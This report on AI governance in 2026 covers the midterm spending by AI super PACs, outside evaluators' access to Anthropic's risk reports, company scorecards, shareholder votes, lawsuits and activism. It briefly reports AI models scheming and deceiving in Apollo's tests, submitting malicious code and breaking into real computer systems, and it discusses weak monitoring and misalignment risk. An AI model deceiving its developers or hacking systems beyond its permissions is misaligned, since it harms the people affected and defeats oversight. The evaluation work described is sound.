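Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 were elected to Congress, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by its rival, Public First. But many of the 41 held safe seats, and White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losers. Leading the Future's largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $3.2 million on her according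 to FEC records, or $4.8 million according to press reports. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The opposite side's record is less impressive than it looks. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together say that all 11 of their targets lost, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, and Republicans still lost heavily (Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026)).

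The results for other outside groups show how strongly party predicted success. In the general election, 44% of all outside money backed winners, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). The share was 3% for the main Republican Senate super PAC and 100% for its Democratic counterpart. This gap does not mean that one had far better strategists than the other. Almost any group that attacked Republicans in close races would have had a record like Tomorrow Together's.

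Public First supported candidates of both parties with the same kind of money, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican and the industry's network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Party explains these results better than either network's position on AI.

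Jimmy Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles is the main exception. Gomez was a Democrat, so a swing against Republicans cannot explain his loss. Think Big had endorsed him but spent no money on him. Guardrails Alliance spent money opposing him and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzales-Torres, who beat him. His loss is the best evidence that Guardrails Alliance's money mattered, although one race proves little, and voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

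Public opinion on AI also moved independently of the networks. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this cycle, according to ynet. AI super PACs supplied less than 2% of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending on congressional races, so they probably did more to follow public opinion than to shape it.

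Most of the successful messages were about jobs, children and electricity, which supports campaigners' advice to start with visible harms. Some winning candidates also talked about catastrophe. Abdul El-Sayed called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the subject as an existential crisis, then won Michigan's Senate seat. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

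Winning candidates do not always follow their donors. Governor-elect Donalds endorsed state AI rules after accepting Leading the Future's help. The network also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Donors may still gain access to such politicians, and access is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one, because either chamber can block a bill and the president can veto it.

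In January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded supporters of regulation after the election, so those supporters will need at least four Republican senators. Public First's attempt to elect Republicans who favour AI safeguards mostly failed. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was one of the few it backed who won.

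## Working with companies: evaluations, frameworks and scorecards

Congress is unlikely to pass strict AI rules soon, so companies still set many of their own rules for testing and releasing their most capable models. Some organisations try to influence those rules by testing models, reviewing companies' risk assessments or helping to design safety frameworks. Others grade the companies, mostly from published evidence.

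### Evaluators with access

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, a pooled fund at Longview Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

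Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers or users. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release that version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic replied that the version had a bug, which it had since fixed, and released a later version. Apollo's advice and the bug became public only because Anthropic described them in its report on the model.

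The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, which pays for its tests, but it depends on companies' goodwill because no British law requires them to hand over a model before release. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests with internet access.

### How a review is arranged

Since 2025 Anthropic has asked METR to review documents in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied drafts with and without redactions, other internal materials, written answers and staff interviews. In a March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also saw passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR says that,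 to protect confidential information, only those of its researchers who are directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Evaluators and companies argue mainly about what evaluators can publish, because the details that show how dangerous a model is may also be trade secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

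The terms have three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact passages. METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

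### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's latest risk report, published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. As ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted, the company raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The main steps of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are:

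- The models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is likely to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations is also likely to do little harm.
- Safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment, and are "somewhat likely" to limit the damage if the misalignment is everywhere.

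In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) asked whether this argument justified the rating. They worked only from the internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact their review, though it did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

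The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training or safeguards, so their conclusion will stop holding as models get better at acting covertly. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

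The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the full text. But the public still has to rely on METR's account of what the examples showed.

A second review, published on 5 November, covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much deeper access this time, seeing internal data and interviewing Anthropic's researchers, but the review was much more heavily redacted. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An accompanying report estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving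 about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk were redacted.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His argument is reasonable, but it also applies to most of the evidence about how quickly AI is improving, so the public may often learn METR's conclusions without the reasons for them.

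Outside review has had some visible effects at Anthropic. In May 2026 METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)). METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and published an updated review alongside the original. By August Anthropic rated the same risk "low". Anthropic had also searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real computer systems and had found three. Its staff found a fourth by accident, in transcripts the search had missed, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

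### Whether access makes evaluators dependent

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the comparison absurd. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

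Gyges also objects to METR's finances, because METR receives free tokens worth a lot of money and some of its funding is linked to investors in Anthropic. METR received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. The objection to the tokens is weaker than it looks, because METR needs them to test the models and does not resell them. The strongest part of the criticism is the threat of losing access, because METR cannot test the models without it.

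Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, offers a partial reply. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether the evaluators were competent and tough enough. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to rely on their judgement. Publication would also help companies learn from one another, and would involve scientists who gain less from rapid AI progress. METR came fairly close to this standard in its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, although it did not publish the prompts it used.

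METR's November review was much further from that standard because Anthropic withheld important evidence. Access has not silenced METR, which has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen, including its criticism of the February report. But this record does not show whether METR would be equally frank if it thought a model should not be released, when the company would have far more to lose.

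A law requiring companies to admit auditors would largely solve the problem of companies withdrawing access. SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed, and the White House standards of September let companies choose their own auditors. Even with public authority, a government institute may hesitate to offend companies it wants to attract.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

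Companies also run their own safety bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for biological risks, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is useful because competitors usually keep such information from each other. When the forum was founded, critics said the companies were trying to show they could regulate themselves. Only companies can be members, so civil-society groups can't vote on its work or resign in protest.

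The Partnership on AI includes civil society groups as well as companies. Its more than 100 partners also include universities and media organisations. In 2019 it reported that most of the experts it consulted thought risk-assessment tools were not ready to help US courts decide whom to imprison. In 2023 it published voluntary guidance on deploying large models safely and on labelling synthetic media.

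Access Now left the partnership in October 2020. It said it had found no sign that the partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and it wanted to focus on campaigning for outright bans on facial recognition and similar surveillance. A body that includes the sellers of a technology is unlikely to call for banning it, so Access Now could probably achieve more from outside. Groups that want better labelling or documentation have more reason to stay.

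### Safety frameworks and how companies are run

Think tanks, especially GovAI, have published detailed advice on how AI companies should manage risk. In a 2023 survey led by GovAI's Jonas Schuett, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society judged 50 proposed practices. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. Schuett has also argued that each company needs an internal audit team that reports to the board rather than the managers whose work it checks. A 2024 GovAI paper proposed grading safety frameworks on seven criteria, including whether the framework is credible, whether staff will comply with it and whether outsiders can scrutinise it.

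METR probably had the most influence on the frameworks. In 2023 it proposed that companies decide in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Careers* says most major developers now have these policies. By February 2025, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had also published frameworks. Sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, so governments deserve part of the credit.

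Companies have been much more willing to publish frameworks than to bind themselves. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and added regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and a requirement that senior leaders, the board and a special trust approve major advances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the result a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility when Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised it.

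Anthropic has an unusual corporate structure in which a trust, whose members hold no shares, chooses part of the board. The trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so for the August report when Anthropic published it (thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### Scorecards

Organisations can rate companies without their permission. The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Seven experts then grade each area, using their own weights, and the institute averages the results. The July 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June, so it does not reflect the Hugging Face break-in.

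| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
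| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies scored highest on sharing information and lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very capable AI. The panel also considered present harms and criticised Anthropic's military work. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

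Some of the grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, because the reviewers gave them some credit for Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, which operates under the same regulation and also has no framework, got an F. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. It also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the seven reviewers is Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, which has received a grant from the institute. These ties matter more for how harshly the panel grades all the companies than for how it ranks them.

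SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the frameworks themselves, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a December 2025 study, it scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and they received between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The frameworks most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development. AI Lab Watch, a site set up in 2024 by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they were actually doing to avert catastrophe, and none scored close to 50%.

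Ranking Digital Rights, which comes from the digital rights movement, has rated technology and telecoms companies since 2015. It examines their published policies on governance, free expression and privacy, including how they use algorithms and target advertising. In its 2022 scorecard of 14 large platforms, Twitter came first with 56%. The list included Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A company could therefore score well by explaining how it handles users' data while having no plan for a model that escapes its control. Conversely, a company could do well in SaferAI's rating by having an excellent framework for catastrophic risks while treating its users' data badly.

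No frontier company appears to have publicly credited a rating for a change in its practices. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a fuller safety framework, but legal deadlines in the EU and the US were approaching, and several competitors also updated their frameworks. Similarly, Apple published its first human rights policy in 2020 after poor governance marks from Ranking Digital Rights, but also after a large shareholder vote. Ratings may work mainly through journalists, investors and legislators, who can use them to compare companies easily. Ratings are weakest when companies abandon a promise together, as with the pause pledges, because each company can keep its place in the ranking.

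## Pressing companies from outside: shareholders, courts, staff and campaigns

A company can ignore a bad rating or refuse an evaluator access to its models. Shareholder resolutions, lawsuits, staff protests and public campaigns do not need the company's consent, and a resolution or lawsuit usually obliges it to respond.

### Shareholder resolutions

A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, lets small investors put questions to a vote at companies listed in the United States. To submit a proposal, a shareholder must own a minimum of between $2,000 and $25,000 of stock, depending on how long they have held it, according to PRI's *Amend Article X of the Bylaws at Tesla Motors*. The company must print an eligible proposal in the voting papers it sends to all shareholders, so the filer does not have to pay for a mailing. Most of these votes are advisory, and a board may ignore even a majority vote.

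Unions were among the first to use the rule on AI. For the 2024 annual meetings, funds linked to the AFL-CIO asked Apple, Disney and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, ruled that Apple and Disney had to hold the vote, CIO Dive reported. An Apple shop employee read the proposal out at the company's meeting. The proposals won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix (Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders*).

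Open MIC, a nonprofit that works mainly through investors, has concentrated on misinformation. In 2024 it joined Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, and Ekō, a campaign group, in asking Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, for yearly reports on the risks of false content made with generative AI. Both proposals failed, but Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) reports that they won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. The independent vote excludes the special shares, with ten votes each, that let the founders of both companies outvote everyone else.

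Support has since collapsed. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won 21.4% on average in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Investors meanwhile filed more of them than ever. Alphabet's ballot of June 2026 gives a good idea of who files:

| Request to Alphabet | Lead filer | All votes | Without insiders' ten-vote shares (estimate) |
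|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Explain climate goals, given data centres' power demand | Trillium, a sustainable investment firm | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for the United Church of Canada's pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% |
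| Report on water use in AI development | Inspire Investing, a Christian firm | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which estimated the last column by assuming that insiders cast all their ten-vote shares against every proposal. Open MIC gives 28.9% for the misinformation proposal, which matches the figure here almost exactly once abstentions are left out.

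The founders' control explains why no shareholder proposal passes at Alphabet, but not why support has declined. Among independent shareholders, support for a report on misinformation fell from 45.7% to 28.9% in two years. Amazon has no such share structure, and the best result there in 2026 was 18.4%, for a report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets. A request that Amazon set up an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001%. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that shareholder proposals on all subjects averaged 27.9% in 2026, though that average includes governance proposals, which investors usually like. Glass Lewis thinks investors want a clearly identified problem before they overrule a board.

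Boards usually answer that they already do what the proposal asks. Alphabet told shareholders that the church pension plan's request was unnecessary because the company had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. Shopify's board called a responsible-AI proposal a "solution in search of a problem" before shareholders rejected it (McLauchlan (2026), in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). Vote counts probably understate slightly how well shareholder proposals work, because filers sometimes withdraw a proposal when a company promises to act.

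### What the flotations changed

Shareholders cannot use Rule 14a-8 to put proposals to a private company. Until mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no public shareholders, so investors could press them only through listed backers such as Microsoft. Open MIC and its partners had a misinformation proposal on Microsoft's ballot in December 2023.

SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, went public on 12 June 2026. It is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets companies require shareholders who file proposals to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the company, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. Filers must also canvass the holders of two-thirds of the votes. A pension fund could easily meet the $1 million threshold, but canvassing is expensive, and Elon Musk's majority would defeat the proposal anyway. SpaceX shareholders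 must also take disputes to private arbitration and may not bring class actions. Manesh (2026), in *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, expects other companies to adopt similar limits on proposals.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November with gentler rules, but the result is similar. A single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, including shareholder proposals. The trust that elects most of the board does not vote on proposals. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their share generally follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. An outside proposal could therefore pass only if the founders support it or are split.

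Anyone who bought Anthropic shares at the flotation must hold $25,000 of them for a year before filing a shareholder proposal, so the first proposals from these investors could not come before late 2027. The rule that lets them file may be gone by then. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish it, arguing that Rule 14a-8 intrudes on state law without authority from Congress (National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026)). Without it, investors would have to print and send their own voting papers unless state law or a company's own rules said otherwise. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) had argued that investors have the most leverage while companies are still writing the terms of a flotation. Insiders kept control of both SpaceX and Anthropic.

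Going public has increased companies' disclosure more than shareholders' voting influence. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks, and campaigners can quote those descriptions. Anthropic said in a filing of 10 November that the damage from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, and that statement appeared in a lawsuit two days later.

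### Lawsuits over chatbots and data

AI governance organisations bring few of the lawsuits against AI companies. Most come from people who say a product harmed them, or from state governments.

| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Legal theory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven users and families, November 2025 | OpenAI | Product liability for psychological harm | Separate suits, possibly the start of a mass case |
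| Google users, November 2025 | Google | Privacy, over claims that Gemini could read private messages | Proposed class action |
| Paul Hebert, May 2026 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Product liability, emotional distress | Filed in San Francisco |
| Florida's attorney general, June 2026 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Unfair and deceptive trade practices | Pending |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Consumer protection, mainly of minors | Pending |
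| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division | Unfair competition | Pending |

*November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) covers the two cases from that month. Its writers work for the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit. Hebert alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four messages about suicide, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026). Commercial law firms do much of this legal work. Lieff Cabraser, for example, represents people whose childhood photos other users turned into sexual images with Grok or with apps built on Stability AI's models.

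These cases treat a chatbot as a defective product, so a plaintiff must show that it caused a particular injury. A win would bring compensation and might make companies redesign their products, but it would have little bearing on models the public never uses.

The state cases go further. Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Consumer-protection lawyers are now making a demand that existential-risk groups have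 made for years.

After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The suit may have contributed, but OpenAI was also dealing with incidents that summer in which its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

In Europe the equivalent tool is a data-protection complaint. noyb's cases against Clearview and OpenAI had mixed results. Unions and worker groups may use the same law. Batt and Dinçer reported that Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit, was preparing a collective action against Uber over its use of AI to set pay.

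### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against five companies. It would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

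California's unfair competition law lets a court stop business practices that break other laws or established public policy. The nonprofits' argument runs roughly as follows:

- The companies endanger the public and interfere with other people's computers, which makes their work a public nuisance. The complaint cites the Hugging Face break-in and attacks on government websites.
- The companies cannot blame the models, because California law bars a developer from arguing in its defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.
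- The companies admit the danger. The complaint quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four.
- The nonprofits have suffered a loss of their own, because they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat.

The claim about diverted resources is meant to give the nonprofits standing to sue, since a future extinction cannot. It has a reasonable chance of succeeding because California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation may sue under this law if it spent resources countering a threat to its mission.

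The remedy is much harder to win. A judge would have to define "more capable", supervise five companies' research and accept responsibility for a decision that Congress has avoided. Two earlier lawsuits made similar requests, and neither stopped OpenAI. The Clarkson Law Firm's 2023 class action over personal data asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products (Courthouse News), and a Hawaii resident later sought to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved it safe. In the Hawaii case, the company argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The five defendants will probably make a similar argument. The nonprofits' case is stronger than the earlier ones because they can point to break-ins, but an order against specific practices, such as testing hacking agents with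 internet access, seems much more likely than a general halt.

The suit's plaintiffs are also unusual. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an AP report carried by Boston 25 News, describes them as online safety and consumer groups. They are using the law that rights groups know best to ask for what PauseAI and ControlAI want.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which also controlled the commercial arm created later. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control. Charity law gave outsiders a way to challenge the plan, because the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, must protect charitable assets.

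Public Citizen asked California to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status in early 2024, before the conversion plan was public, and wrote again after Musk sued the company (Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*). A coalition of California nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, later called for the charity's assets to go to a truly independent body. Encode filed a brief in Musk's case, and in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed their own, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission they had signed up for. An open letter that month, "Not For Private Gain", asked both attorneys general to block the conversion.

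In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Companies rarely give outsiders that much credit, so this is better evidence of influence than most campaigns have.

The critics did not stop there. In September 2025 Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. They approved the restructuring the next month with these main terms:

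- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion.
- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.

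The nonprofit formally kept control, as some people had wanted, but those who wanted an independent charity did not get one, since most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Public Citizen also argued unsuccessfully against the stake. Florida's 2026 lawsuit named both the foundation and the company as defendants.

During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, among them Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. That was a fair question for some of them, since Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute and Encode had taken his side in court on the restructuring. But Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them, and Encode's Nathan Calvin said the subpoena also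 demanded private messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's case. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised the subpoenas. Whatever the motive, answering a subpoena takes a small nonprofit money and staff time, and that may discourage other small groups from criticising the company.

### Staff

Employees can press companies because they know things that outsiders cannot find out, and because the best researchers are hard to replace. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", asking companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

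Some of this is now law in California, where SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Congress has not passed an equivalent. Groups such as the Signals Network, Psst and the AI Whistleblower Initiative offer potential whistleblowers legal help, secure ways to share information or advice on whether to speak out. The public doesn't see most of their successes, because good advisers keep their clients' names secret.

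Open protest has a mixed record. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel. The next year around 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of military work. A recognised union would be harder to ignore than a sit-in, although British law obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

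OpenAI staff had a clearer success in 2026, when their protest made Greg Brockman drop his second gift to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin add that their newsletter's reporting helped start the protest. The link between the protest and the reversal is convincing because the demand was specific and Brockman reversed his decision quickly. The demand also concerned his own money and political reputation, and a leader can give way on those more easily than on a product or a contract.

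### Campaigns, protests and boycotts

The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded in 2024, is one of very few groups that exist mainly to campaign about AI companies' conduct. It monitors changes to companies' safety policies and publicises broken promises. In 2025, it and the Tech Oversight Project published a large collection of documents about OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI replied publicly to the Midas Project's complaint about SB 53 and made a partial concession.

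Street protest is more common but has fewer measurable results. PauseAI has demonstrated outside Google DeepMind, Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and DeepMind. On 9 November 2026 police arrested five people who had blocked a staff entrance at Anthropic's Manhattan offices. They came from Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit, and objected that Anthropic's flotation and the AI boom could crash the economy, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. These three groups would not usually be listed as AI governance organisations.

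In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Such boycotts are difficult in practice because much of AI companies' revenue comes from businesses, and only the company knows how many people cancelled or why.

Some campaigns aim to stop a company from writing its own rules. In March 2026 EPIC joined child-safety and civil-society groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot initiative on children's safety. EPIC (2026) said the initiative would protect OpenAI by limiting families' right to sue, which suggests that the groups see lawsuits as a real threat to the company.

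### Companies or legislators

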